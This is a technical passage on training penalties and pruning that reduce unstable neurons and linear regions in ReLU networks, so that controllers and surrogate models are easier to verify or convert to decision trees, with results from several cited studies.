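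The next table shows the same neuron at different values of the adjustable gain s in z = −s(p + v). Both slopes are with respect to s.

| Gain s | L | U | RS loss | Slope of RS loss | Distance | Slope of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5 | 1.00 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 3 | 0.96 | 1.1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.2 | −0.51 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.88 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

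The RS loss acts strongly only on neurons that are already close to stable. It also keeps acting after a neuron is stable, which builds a safety margin but shrinks the controller's gain for longer than necessary. The distance penalty stops acting as soon as the neuron is stable.

The flat part of the RS loss should matter less for Xiao and colleagues' purpose. They computed L and U over a small ball around each image, where the pre-activation varies little, so L · U is seldom a large negative number. Large negative products are common over an entire state set.

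### Bound widths and the relaxation gap

Tsay proposes two more penalties, which aim at the speed of mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs). A MILP describes a neuron with pre-activation z and output y by an on/off variable a and four constraints:

y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z − L · (1 − a), y ≤ U · a

The constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. Stable neurons don't need this variable. To avoid trying every combination of values for the unstable neurons, the solver first solves a relaxed problem in which each a can take any value between 0 and 1. The closer the relaxed answer is to the true one, the fewer combinations the solver has to examine.

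At the origin, the saturated controller's first neuron has z = 1 and outputs 1. In the relaxed problem, with L = −3 and U = 5, it can output anything from 1 to 2.5. The second neuron has z = −1 and outputs 0, but the relaxed problem allows values up to 1.5. The relaxed control input can therefore be as low as −1 + 1 − 1.5 = −1.5, while the true input is 0, so the relaxation gap at the origin is 1.5.

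One penalty is the relaxation gap, averaged over some training points. Computing it requires solving a linear program for each point, though Tsay found that one point per training batch can be enough. Solving the linear program also gives the sensitivities that training uses as the gradient.

The other penalty is the average bound width, U − L. Both neurons of the saturated controller have a width of 8. In each layer, a neuron's width is the sum of its inputs' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight, so reducing the weights in one layer also narrows the bounds in all later layers. Narrower bounds tighten the relaxed problem and can make neurons stable. But this penalty also acts on neurons that are already stable, so it would keep reducing the saturated controller's gain after only one affine law was left.

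These penalties help with exact conversion only if they make neurons stable. A network can have almost no relaxation gap and still have as many linear regions as before.

### Experiments on classifiers

Xiao and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. They then used a MILP solver to check, for each test image, whether a change of up to 0.1 in every pixel could change the answer (pixel values run from 0 to 1). Their baseline was adversarial training, which trains the network on deliberately altered images. They added four measures one after another:

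| Training | Unstable neurons per image | Average solve time (s) | Images proved robust | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 1,518 | 2,970 | 19.00% | 99.17% |
| + L1 penalty on the weights | 505 | 22.0 | 82.17% | 99.00% |
| + removal of very small weights | 503 | 11.7 | 89.13% | 98.99% |
| + removal of ReLUs that rarely switch | 278 | 6.4 | 91.58% | 98.94% |
| + RS loss | 101 | 0.49 | 94.33% | 98.68% |

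The solver had an hour per image for the baseline, which it checked on only 100 images, and two minutes per image for the others, so their solve times are only roughly comparable. Most of the speed-up came from the simpler measures, but the RS loss made verification another 13 times faster and lowered accuracy by a quarter of a percentage point. A network trained with a higher weight on the RS loss had 16% as many unstable neurons as one trained without the loss. Its verification was 65 times faster, and its accuracy was one percentage point lower.

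The RS loss lowered test accuracy more on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. With pixel changes of up to 8/255, accuracy fell from 50.69% to 40.45%, while the number of unstable neurons fell from 666 to 54 per image and the share of images proved robust rose from 7.09% to 20.27%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a robust classifier for these images may need more unstable neurons.

Xu and colleagues tested the RS loss and two other methods with six ways of estimating the bounds. In a digit classifier with two layers of 256 neurons, the RS loss with plain intervals raised the share of stable neurons by 26 percentage points without reducing accuracy. With six such layers and symbolic intervals, the gain was 55 points. Verifiers solved up to 5.9 times as many problems within the time limit.

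Another of their methods, bias shaping, needs no penalty. Every few training steps, the program finds the unstable neurons that are closest to stable and changes their biases just enough to move the nearer bound to zero. For the first neuron of the saturated controller, this would add 3 to the bias. On the two-layer classifier, bias shaping made another 7% of the neurons stable but lowered accuracy by just over one percentage point. The sudden change in bias alters the network's output, and the following training steps have to correct the resulting errors.

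### Experiments on surrogate models

Tsay's networks are closer to controllers, but they are used as surrogate models. They approximate a function that is complicated or takes a lot of computation, so that an optimizer can search the network instead. The search covers a whole box of inputs, so a neuron counts as stable only if it is stable over that box. Likewise, a neuron in a controller counts as stable only if it is stable over the controller's whole state set.

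The main tests use three standard functions of two variables with several valleys or peaks. Tsay trained networks with two, three or five layers of 25 neurons on at least 100,000 sampled points, with each penalty at three weights. A MILP solver then had 30 minutes to find each network's minimum. These are the results for the five-layer networks at the middle weight, λ = 0.001. The figures for unstable neurons and solve times come from the Peaks function, and the test errors are averages over all three functions.

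| Penalty | Unstable neurons (of 125) | Solve time (s) | Test error relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124.9 | over 1,800 | 1.00 |
| RS loss | 115.0 | 1,774 | 1.00 |
| Distance to stability | 67.4 | 0.57 | 1.34 |
| Bound width | 64.7 | 0.17 | 1.75 |
| Relaxation gap | 124.8 | 124 | 2.17 |
| Bound width and relaxation gap | 59.4 | 0.12 | 3.75 |

The fastest solve was roughly 10,000 times faster than the baseline. The RS loss left nearly all neurons unstable, as expected from its vanishing gradient, and raising its weight tenfold reduced the number of unstable neurons only to 111. The relaxation-gap penalty shortened the solve time but did not change the number of unstable neurons, so it would not make an exact conversion smaller.

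At λ = 0.0001, the distance and bound-width penalties each left about 92 unstable neurons, and the test error was about 20% lower than without a penalty. At λ = 0.01, the error was 6.5 times the baseline with the distance penalty and 11 times with the bound-width penalty. Training took up to twice as long with either penalty at the two higher values of λ, and roughly four to eleven times as long when it included the relaxation gap.

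The approach also worked with more inputs. For a five-variable function and a network of 250 neurons, the combined penalty at its lowest weight cut unstable neurons from 250 to 88 and the solve time from over 30 minutes to half a second. In another test, the network predicted the costs of opening some of 50 possible facilities. The bound-width penalty at its highest weight cut unstable neurons from 125 to 19 and the solve time from 702 seconds to 0.2 seconds, and predictions became slightly more accurate. That weight worked best here but did the most damage on the two-variable functions, so a developer has to tune λ for each task.

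Tsay reports the number of unstable neurons and solve times, but not the number of linear regions. If the typical number of regions grows with the number of unstable neurons N as in Hanin and Rolnick's estimate, N^d / d! for d inputs, then halving the unstable neurons divides the regions by about 4 with two state variables and by about 16 with four. This is a rough guess, because the estimate is for random networks and these penalties make the weights less random. About 65 unstable neurons and two inputs would still mean some 2,000 regions. A tree has to list all of them, whereas a solver can find the minimum of such a network in a fraction of a second without visiting most of them.

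### Stability as a by-product of robust training

Some training methods make neurons stable without penalizing unstable ones directly. Certified training computes an upper bound on the worst loss that a small change to the input could cause, and minimizes that bound instead of the ordinary loss. Unstable neurons loosen the bound, so minimizing it tends to leave fewer of them.

Shi and colleagues found that certified training with interval bounds makes far more neurons always off than always on. An always-off neuron outputs zero, so it has no interval to propagate, while an always-on neuron passes its whole interval to the next layer. Classification suffers when too many neurons are off. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, also observed sparser activations in classifiers produced by certified training.

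Always-on and always-off neurons reduce the number of regions equally well, but always-on neurons are better for control because they still carry information about the state. A controller whose neurons are all on can apply any affine law that its layer widths allow. If a whole layer is off, the control input is constant and there is no feedback. The distance penalty moves each neuron to the nearer side, so in the saturated controller one neuron becomes always on and the other always off.

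Shi and colleagues add batch normalization to every layer to keep more neurons alive. The normalization centers the pre-activations on zero and then applies a trainable shift. This could be counterproductive for a controller, because a neuron whose range over the state set is centered on zero is unstable.

Certified training can greatly reduce accuracy. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, ordinary training reached 91.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the certified methods reached between 48% and 54% for pixel changes of up to 8/255. On MNIST, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, even for changes of up to 0.3. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which adding the RS loss to certified training brought no improvement.

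### Stability in a small ball and over the whole state set

The results on classifiers concern stability in a small ball around each test image, so they do not carry over directly to controllers. A neuron that is always on in the ball around one image and always off in the ball around another counts as stable for both images and still helps to tell them apart. The network can therefore have many linear regions, as long as few of their borders pass near the test images.

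For a controller, the only set to consider is the state set. A neuron that is stable over this whole set adds no nonlinearity, so a stability penalty over the set reaches zero only when the controller is a single affine law. Xu and colleagues similarly remark that if the perturbation ball covers a classifier's whole input domain, the classifier can be robust only by giving the same answer everywhere.

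Stability becomes rarer long before the ball reaches that size. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, trained digit classifiers with the RS loss for pixel changes of up to 0.3 and then measured the share of stable neurons in balls of different radii:

| Network | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
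| Smallest (0.16 million parameters) | 68.0% | 25.2% | 2.4% |
| Largest (1.9 million parameters) | 48.4% | 4.3% | 0.0% |

Xiao and colleagues had only about 100 unstable neurons per image at radius 0.3, but they also used an L1 penalty and removed weights and ReLUs, in addition to using the RS loss. Liu and colleagues' own method, which compares activation patterns at nearby inputs, kept about half of the neurons stable at that radius. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) likewise finds that the number of unstable neurons during certified training grows with the allowed input change.

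### Collapse to an affine law

A penalty over the whole state set can weaken a controller before it removes a single region. Suppose we train the saturated controller to imitate the original one by changing only its gain s. The task loss is the mean squared error over the box, and the penalty is the average distance to stability, 4s − 1, which reaches zero at s = 0.25. Without a penalty, the best gain is 1. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, it falls to about 0.47. Near the origin, this controller's output is less than half the original's, but the controller still has three regions. Once λ reaches about 0.30, the best gain is exactly 0.25 and the controller is a single affine law.

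In a network with many neurons, some become stable before others, so the number of unstable neurons can fall gradually, as it does in Tsay's experiments. But each neuron that remains unstable contributes to the penalty, and training reduces that contribution by flattening the neuron. The neurons that a controller needs most, such as those that represent a motor's limits, may have the largest distances and so be penalized the most.

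In Tsay's facility-location tests, an L1 penalty on the weights at λ = 0.01 made the network collapse to an almost constant function, and the prediction error became about ten times as large. The solver needed only 0.03 seconds for a three-layer network, the fastest time of all. Combining the penalties on bound width and relaxation gap caused a similar collapse in the deeper networks at the same λ. A developer who looked only at solve times or unstable neurons would choose these networks. The equivalent mistake with a controller would be to accept a tree with one leaf without checking whether its affine law still controls the system.

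A single affine law may be enough if the system is nearly linear on the state set and the inputs stay within their limits. For example, one law is enough for the saturated controller when |p| and |v| are at most 0.4.

### Asking for stability cell by cell

One remedy is to divide the state set into cells, compute L and U on each cell, and average the penalty over the cells. As in a classifier, a neuron may then be on in one part of the state set and off in another, but here the cells cover every state.

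For example, a grid can divide the box where |p| and |v| are at most 2 into 16 unit squares. The saturated controller's first neuron switches along the line p + v = 1, which passes through the interior of three squares. In each of them, its pre-activation ranges from −1 to 1, so the distance to stability is 1. The neuron is stable in the other 13 squares, so the average penalty is 3/16, or about 0.19, instead of 3 for the whole box. The second neuron gives the same result.

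A neuron's penalty now depends mainly on how many cells its switching surface crosses. The penalty discourages long switching surfaces and neurons that switch back and forth, but no longer requires that a neuron never switch. Smaller cells also have tighter interval bounds because the state varies less within them.

The penalty allows more nonlinearity when the cells are smaller. With one cell, it is the original penalty, and it shrinks towards zero as the cells get smaller. The number of cells grows quickly with the number of state variables. With four intervals per variable, there are 16 cells for two variables and 256 for four. With many cells, training would have to use a random selection of them at each step.

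The cells are used only to compute the penalty and need not appear in the converted controller. Direct conversion gives a tree with three leaves. If the tree first split the box into the 16 squares, it would have 22 leaves, because six of the squares contain a switching line.

A verifier can use a neuron's stability on one cell even if the neuron is unstable elsewhere. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024) describes a verifier that divides the input set by fixing some neurons as on or off, then looks for other neurons that have become stable in the remaining part. The tree procedure of Chang and colleagues does the same at each node. Neither method changes the network, so the proof or the tree holds for the original.

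Work on controllers has so far used a similar division for a different purpose, to prove that the controlled system settles at its target. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that proves this if it decreases at every step. The decrease must hold throughout a region of interest, not just around sampled states, and branch-and-bound divides this region into smaller parts during training to obtain tighter bounds.

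*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that tests verifiers on networks from this method. The benchmark consists of a controller and a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor that moves in a plane. A small ReLU network replaces the quadrotor's equations of motion, so ReLUs are the only nonlinear functions the verifier has to handle. The verifier must prove the Lyapunov condition on randomly chosen rings of states where the Lyapunov function lies between two values. Training targets this condition and not the number of linear regions, so any neurons that become stable on parts of the state space are a by-product.

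## Penalties on changes of activation pattern between states

A stability penalty requires bounds on every pre-activation over a whole set of states. A simpler way to discourage switching is to evaluate the network at two neighboring states and compare the activation patterns. If the patterns rarely differ, few region borders lie between neighboring states. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a penalty on this idea, activation pattern alignment (APA), in *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. They applied it to safety certificates and to networks that predict a system's motion, but not to controllers.

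### How activation pattern alignment counts switches

At each training step, the program takes a batch of N states and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each. For every hidden neuron, it compares the pre-activation z at the original state with the pre-activation z̃ at the noisy copy. If the neuron switches between the two states, z and z̃ have opposite signs and their product is negative. The penalty is

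L_APA = α · (1/N) · Σ min(z · z̃, 0) / min(fixed(z · z̃), −ε)

The sum runs over all states in the batch and all hidden neurons. The coefficient α sets the strength of the penalty, and ε = 0.0001 prevents division by zero. "Fixed" means that training does not differentiate the denominator.

If z and z̃ have the same sign, the numerator is zero. If they have opposite signs, then unless zz̃ is within ε of zero, the numerator equals the denominator and the term is 1. The penalty is therefore roughly α times the average number of neurons that switch between a state and its noisy copy.

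For example, the first neuron of the saturated controller has pre-activation z = 1 − p − v. At the state (0.5, 0.45), z is 0.05. If the noise moves the state to (0.6, 0.5), z̃ is −0.1. The product zz̃ is −0.005, and dividing it by itself gives 1.

A plain count of activation changes would have a gradient of zero. Holding the denominator fixed and differentiating only the numerator avoids this, giving a slope of 1/z with respect to z and 1/z̃ with respect to z̃, which are 20 and −10 here. A gradient step pushes both values toward zero, and pushes harder on the one closer to zero. Lowering the bias by slightly more than 0.05 removes the change in activation by turning the neuron off at both states.

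This step only moves the switching line, from p + v = 1 to about p + v = 0.95, where it separates other pairs of states. Over a large batch, opposing pushes mostly cancel, and the remaining push tends to move switching lines to where they cross less of the sampled area. The gradient also shrinks a switching neuron's incoming weights and bias by the same factor, which narrows the range of its pre-activation but doesn't move the switching line.

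### Border density and the number of regions

APA measures how much border the state set contains, which is not the same as the number of regions. Suppose the sampled states are spread evenly over the state set and the noise is small. A neuron switches if the noise carries the state across its switching surface, which depends on the distance to the surface and on the part of the noise at right angles to it. Averaging over both gives

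sign changes per state ≈ 0.8 · σ · (total area of switching surfaces) / (volume of the state set)

where 0.8 is √(2/π), the average size of a standard normal variable. With two state variables, "area" means length and "volume" means area.

Hanin and Rolnick study nearly the same quantity, the density of region borders, which is the volume of the borders divided by the volume of the set that contains them. With one state variable, the borders are points and there is one more region than there are borders, but with more variables the density doesn't determine the number of regions. They prove that the density in random networks is proportional to the number of neurons. In digit classifiers, the typical distance from an input to the nearest border stayed close to its initial value throughout ordinary training.

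The next table compares the two measures on the box where p and v lie between −2 and 2, with σ = 0.1.

| Switching lines | Total length | Sign changes per state | Linear regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated controller, gain 1 | 8.5 | 0.042 | 3 |
| Saturated controller, gain 0.26 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 3 |
| Saturated controller plus a second-layer neuron with zero output weight | 14.5 | 0.072 | 6 |
| Ten vertical lines | 40 | 0.20 | 11 |
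| Five vertical and five horizontal lines | 40 | 0.20 | 36 |

Lowering the gain from 1 to 0.26 reduces the penalty by 95% but removes no regions, because the lines only move into the corners of the box. The grid of five vertical and five horizontal lines has more than three times as many regions as the ten vertical lines but the same penalty, because crossing lines create extra regions without adding length.

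The penalty works best at removing switching that the controller does not need. The second-layer neuron in the table has no effect on the control input, so training can make it stable without increasing the task loss. Doing so cuts the penalty by 41% and reduces the tree from six leaves to three.

As with removing unstable neurons, thinning out the borders reduces the number of regions more when there are more state variables.

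The penalty is not sensitive to regions much thinner than the noise scale σ. If a neuron is on only in such a thin strip, the noise usually moves a nearby state all the way across it, so the neuron is off both before and after the move. The strip then adds little to the penalty, but the converted tree still needs a leaf for it.

### Tests on nine control tasks

Yang and colleagues train a value network V to mark the states from which a system stays safe under a given controller. A constraint function h is zero or negative at states that are acceptable now. The ideal V(x) is the highest value that h ever reaches when the system starts at x, so the states with V(x) ≤ 0 form the feasible region, from which the system never violates the constraint. A trained network only approximates this function, so a verifier has to prove two conditions over the whole state set:

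1. If V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
2. If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x)) ≤ 0, where f(x) is the next state.

A MILP solver searches for a state that violates either condition. If the equations of motion are nonlinear, a ReLU network replaces them in f so that every function in the MILP is piecewise affine. The second condition then contains the value network twice and the dynamics network once, and the unstable neurons in all three networks introduce on/off variables.

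The program applies APA only when it first fits the networks. In later stages, it searches for states that violate the conditions and corrects the value network there, with no penalty to limit the number of regions.

The benchmark, Cersyve-9, has nine tasks with two to six state variables. The value and dynamics networks each have two hidden layers of 32 neurons. In eight tasks, the controller is a linear law with limits on its output. The ninth, Robot Dog, uses a neural policy, but a single network learns the combined dynamics of the robot and its policy, so APA never acts on the policy itself.

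Yang and colleagues compared APA with two other regularizers. Weight decay penalizes the squares of the weights. The signal-to-noise loss comes from certified training, where it is meant to make neurons more stable. They estimated the number of regions by counting the patterns at a million random states:

- In dynamics networks, APA reduced the average number of regions about fivefold. Both weight decay and the signal-to-noise loss increased it.
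- In value networks, APA reduced the number about fourfold. Weight decay reduced it less, and the signal-to-noise loss increased it again.

Geometry may explain the mixed results for weight decay. A first-layer neuron switches at a hyperplane whose distance from the origin is |b|/‖w‖, where b is the neuron's bias and w its weight vector. Shrinking the weights moves this hyperplane outward, perhaps out of the state set, but shrinking the bias moves it back toward the origin.

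A million samples can miss thin or small regions, so the reduction factors could be too low or too high. A network trained without a penalty probably has more small regions, and missing them would make APA look less effective than it is. But if a penalty shrinks regions without removing them, as in the example with gain 0.26, the sampled count falls even though the true count doesn't.

The next table gives the time in seconds for the final verification, which proves both conditions. "Limit" means that the correction stage, including its failed verification attempts, ran for more than two hours or 100,000 iterations.

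| Task | State variables | No penalty | Weight decay | Signal-to-noise loss | APA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double Integrator | 2 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 30.0 | 0.9 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 2,597.5 | 12.4 | 393.3 | 11.6 |
| Lane Keep | 4 | 202.4 | 8.0 | 1,540.9 | 1.4 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | limit | 141.0 | limit | 2.9 |
| Cart Pole | 4 | limit | 133.2 | 1,009.1 | 171.5 |
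| Point Mass | 4 | 1,216.6 | 61.2 | limit | 48.2 |
| Robot Dog | 5 | limit | 1,043.9 | limit | 311.9 |
| Robot Arm | 6 | 178.3 | 7.0 | 1,071.8 | 5.5 |

Training with APA made verification far faster than training without a penalty did. For Quadrotor, the whole procedure did not succeed within two hours without a penalty, whereas with APA the final proof took 2.9 seconds. For Lane Keep, where the equations of motion are linear and APA acted only on the value network, the time fell from 202.4 to 1.4 seconds.

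APA's advantage over weight decay is less consistent. Weight decay was faster on Double Integrator, Pendulum and Cart Pole, and nearly as fast on Unicycle, Point Mass and Robot Arm. APA was clearly better on Lane Keep, Quadrotor and Robot Dog. Since weight decay is a standard option in training software, a developer should try it before writing a special penalty.

### Region count and solver time

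Yang and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between the estimated number of regions and verification time. This fits how a MILP solver works, since it branches on whether neurons are on or off. But the number of regions does not explain all of the speed-up. For Lane Keep, verification became about 145 times faster. If APA reduced the regions of that value network fourfold, as it did on average, the two copies of the network in the MILP would have at most about 16 times fewer combinations of activation patterns. The signal-to-noise loss also made verification faster on three tasks, even though it increased the number of regions on average.

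In *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks*, Plate, Hahn and colleagues (2025) separate the effects more clearly. They trained 1,080 surrogate models of functions with two inputs, using one to ten hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons, and used a MILP solver to find each network's minimum. They counted the linear regions exactly by moving from each region to its neighbors.

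The next table gives three measures as ratios to their values in similar networks trained without the method in question, so 0.5 means half as much. The solve times include only problems that the solver finished within 300 seconds in both versions.

| Method | Width of pre-activation bounds | Linear regions | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on the weights, λ = 10⁻⁷ | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
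| L1 penalty, λ = 10⁻⁶ | 0.13 | 1.09 | 0.21 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 10⁻³ | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Dropout, 10% | 12.8 | 4.10 | 5.8 |
| Dropout, 20% | 15.4 | 3.51 | 4.8 |
| Tighter bounds for the same network | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The weakest L1 penalty cut the solve time by almost three quarters and left the number of regions unchanged. Narrower bounds made the solver faster, as they also did when Plate and colleagues computed tighter bounds for an already trained network. APA may also narrow the bounds as a side effect, because its gradient shrinks the weights of switching neurons.

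For exact conversion, only the linear regions column matters. The penalty with λ = 10⁻⁶ made the solver five times faster but left slightly more regions. Stronger L1 penalties reduced the number of regions, by a factor of 3.5 at λ = 10⁻³, but also made the surrogate models less accurate, especially for the function with the most peaks and valleys.

Dropout switches off random neurons during training, so the network has to learn the same feature in several neurons. Each copy switches at a slightly different place, which would explain why dropout roughly quadrupled the number of regions. Dropout is therefore a poor choice for a controller that will be converted later.

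### How strong to make the penalty

The number of regions in Yang and colleagues' dynamics networks fell quickly as they raised α from 0 to 0.001, and more slowly from there to 0.1. The prediction error rose throughout, and faster at high values of α. They recommend an α between 0.001 and 0.01 for these networks, and used 0.01 in their main tests. At 0.01, the error was much lower than with weight decay or the signal-to-noise loss.

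For value networks, they recommend a much smaller α, around 0.0001. They also measured the share of truly feasible states that the verified certificate still includes. This share fell slowly at first and then faster as α rose, but in the main tests it was larger with APA than with weight decay. The complete method, which adds a term to enlarge the feasible region, included over 90% of the feasible states for Pendulum but only about 40% for Cart Pole and Robot Arm. Without that term, it included just 1.4% for Cart Pole, so APA is not the only reason for the small regions.

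The verifier finds any state where a value network simplified by APA breaks one of the conditions, and the correction stage then usually shrinks the feasible region. The verifier does not check the accuracy of a simplified dynamics network. The proof holds for the motion that this network predicts, so a simpler but less accurate network speeds up verification but makes the result less relevant to the real system.

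A simplified controller has neither problem, because the verifier checks the same network that runs the system. But as with the stability penalties, too large an α can reduce the controller to a single affine law.

A developer who uses APA also has to choose the states at which to apply it. Reinforcement learning collects states along trajectories, which cover a small part of the state set. If APA were applied only to those states, it would not penalize borders elsewhere, but the converted tree would still have to include them. APA needs no rewards or target outputs, so training can draw extra states evenly from the whole state set. Each extra state requires two more evaluations of the network.

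### Penalizing only the edge of the safe set

Some proofs depend only on the regions in one part of the state set. A control barrier function b is a safety certificate that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. To show that the system can always stay inside, a verifier must check that at every state on the edge, some allowed control input keeps the system from leaving. If b is a ReLU network, the verifier can check this region by region, skipping regions that the edge does not cross.

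Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SEEV*, penalize differences in activation pattern only near this edge. They replace each neuron's on/off value with a smooth one, 1/(1 + e^(−kz)), which is close to 1 for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z. For a state x, the list of these values over all neurons is φ(x). The program selects training states where b lies between −1 and 1, groups them into five clusters, and compares all pairs within each cluster:

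L_B = (1/C) · Σ (1/n²) · Σ ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖²

C is the number of clusters and n the number of states in a cluster. The outer sum runs over the clusters and the inner sum over all pairs of states x and y in one cluster.

The clusters are needed because the edge usually curves. If all states on the edge shared one activation pattern, b would be affine there and the edge would be flat, so it could not enclose an obstacle. With several clusters, the pattern can differ from one side of the obstacle to the other.

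Unlike APA, this loss does not measure the length of the borders. If a neuron is clearly on for a fraction q of a cluster's states and clearly off for the rest, it adds 2q(1 − q) to that cluster's term. A neuron that switches once, through the middle of the cluster, adds 0.5, and so does a neuron that alternates between on and off in ten equal stripes, although the striped neuron creates far more regions. APA would penalize the striped neuron about nine times as much as the other, because it has nine borders instead of one.

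Training can also lower the loss without changing any pattern. With k = 4, two states with pre-activations of 0.1 and −0.1 have smooth values of about 0.60 and 0.40, so they add only 0.04 to the sum, while a full switch would add 1. A larger k brings the smooth values closer to a true on/off value, but it can destabilize training. In a test with three random seeds per setting, all runs with k = 4 produced a verified certificate, with 3,265 edge regions on average. Only one run with k = 8 produced a certificate, and it had 1,984 edge regions.

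To count the edge regions exactly, the verifier starts from one of them and flips one neuron at a time, using linear programs to check whether the new region exists and touches the edge. The table shows results for an aircraft that must avoid a tree trunk (three state variables) and a spacecraft approaching a target (six state variables). "Coverage" is the share of the safe region that the certificate includes, relative to training without the penalty.

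| Network | No penalty | Weight 1 | Weight 10 | Weight 50 | Coverage at weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, 4 layers of 8 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 13 | 0.937 |
| Aircraft, 4 layers of 16 | 156 | 170 | 147 | 64 | 1.038 |
| Spacecraft, 2 layers of 8 | 2,868 | 2,753 | 1,559 | 418 | 1.00 |
| Spacecraft, 4 layers of 8 | 6,371 | 6,218 | 3,055 | 627 | 1.00 |
| Spacecraft, 2 layers of 16 | timeout | 204,175 | 68,783 | 13,930 | unknown |

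At the highest weight, the penalty reduced the number of edge regions in the deeper spacecraft network tenfold, and the certificate covered as much of the safe region as before. Coverage fell by about 6% for one aircraft certificate and rose by about 4% for another. A weight of 1 had little effect and sometimes left more regions than no penalty.

The shape of the network affected the number of edge regions more than the penalty did. The last two spacecraft networks both have 32 neurons. The one with two layers of 16, trained with the strongest penalty, still had more than twice as many edge regions as the one with four layers of 8, trained without a penalty.

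Better verifiers can also reduce the computation needed for each region. An earlier exact method had to examine combinations of edge regions that meet, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of regions. Zhang and colleagues first try simpler tests that are often sufficient. On a spacecraft network with 4,918 edge regions, this cut the verification time from 299 to 60 seconds.

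Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, prove that for a system with a fixed controller, the verifier doesn't need to check combinations. It only has to check, in each region that the edge crosses, that the system's motion never lowers b. A failed check also proves that the certificate is wrong, which earlier methods could not prove. The number of checks is proportional to the number of edge regions, so halving the number of regions roughly halves the work.

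Exact conversion cannot use this shortcut, because every linear region in the state set needs its own leaf. Penalizing a controller's pattern changes only near the edge of the safe set would leave most of its tree as large as before. It could still help with a barrier proof, which uses the controller's laws only on that edge. SEEV's controller solves an optimization problem to change a given control input as little as the barrier function requires, so SEEV has no ReLU controller to convert.

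### Penalizing the size of a fitted tree

*Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) and *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) penalize the size of a decision tree directly. Both train a network to behave like a small tree so that doctors can follow its predictions step by step. At intervals during training, the program fits a tree to the network's yes-or-no predictions on a set of examples. The penalty is the average number of tests an example goes through from the root of this tree to a leaf.

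Fitting a tree is not differentiable, so a second, small network learns to estimate the average path length from the main network's weights, and gradient descent uses this estimate as the penalty. The small network trains on recent weight settings and the path lengths of the trees fitted to them. Early in training there are too few of these examples, so the program adds random weight settings and settings from other training runs. With these additions, the method worked for networks with hundreds of neurons.

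In one experiment, a classifier separated points above and below a parabola, some of them mislabeled. Among models with an average path length of up to five tests in the tree, those trained with the tree penalty predicted better than those trained with L1 or squared-weight penalties. Strong versions of the simpler penalties produced nearly straight boundaries that fitted the data badly. The other experiments used recurrent networks, which process sequences, for speech and for medical records of patients with sepsis or HIV, and no experiment involved a controller.

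Unlike an exact conversion, the fitted tree only approximates the network, and each of its tests compares one variable with a threshold. The saturated controller switches along the sloping lines p + v = 1 and p + v = −1. An oblique tree can represent each line with one test, but a tree with single-variable tests can only approximate these lines with a staircase. The penalty would therefore push the controller to switch along vertical and horizontal lines instead.

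The fitted tree also depends only on the network's output, so a neuron that switches without affecting the output leaves the tree unchanged, even though it can double the number of leaves in the exact conversion. And because the penalty averages path lengths over the examples, long branches that few examples reach add little to it, although a verifier has to follow all of them. Wu and colleagues chose the average because a person rarely has to follow those branches.

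In principle, the small network could learn to estimate the number of leaves in the exact oblique tree instead. Training would then target the size of the converted controller rather than a substitute such as border density. But each training example for the small network would require a full conversion. Wu and colleagues use about 100 weight settings at a time for their medical and speech tasks, and Chang and colleagues' conversions took up to a minute each. At that rate, preparing one set of examples could take more than an hour and a half.

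## Pruning neurons and weights

The penalties described so far discourage neurons from switching but keep them all in the network. Pruning removes neurons or weights. Engineers usually prune to save memory and computing time, but pruning can greatly reduce both without removing any linear regions.

### How pruning changes the regions

Structured pruning removes whole neurons. When a first-layer neuron goes, its switching surface goes too, and the regions on either side of it merge.

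Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, which rotates a switching surface but doesn't remove it. For example, the saturated controller's first neuron has pre-activation 1 − p − v and switches along the line p + v = 1. If pruning removes its weight on v, the neuron switches along the vertical line p = 1 instead, and the tree still needs a test for it.

Zeroing weights eliminates a neuron only if a whole row or column of a weight matrix becomes zero. If all incoming weights are zero, the neuron's output is constant, and software can add its contribution to the next layer's biases. If all outgoing weights are zero, the neuron still switches, so the developer has to delete it before the conversion.

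Sparse weights can still reduce the number of regions somewhat, because they make switching surfaces parallel. The next table compares two ways of removing the same share of incoming weights from a single layer of 32 neurons. The first keeps one weight per neuron and distributes these weights evenly over the state variables, so the surfaces form a grid. The second removes whole neurons. The counts assume that the surfaces are otherwise in general position and all their crossings lie inside the state set.

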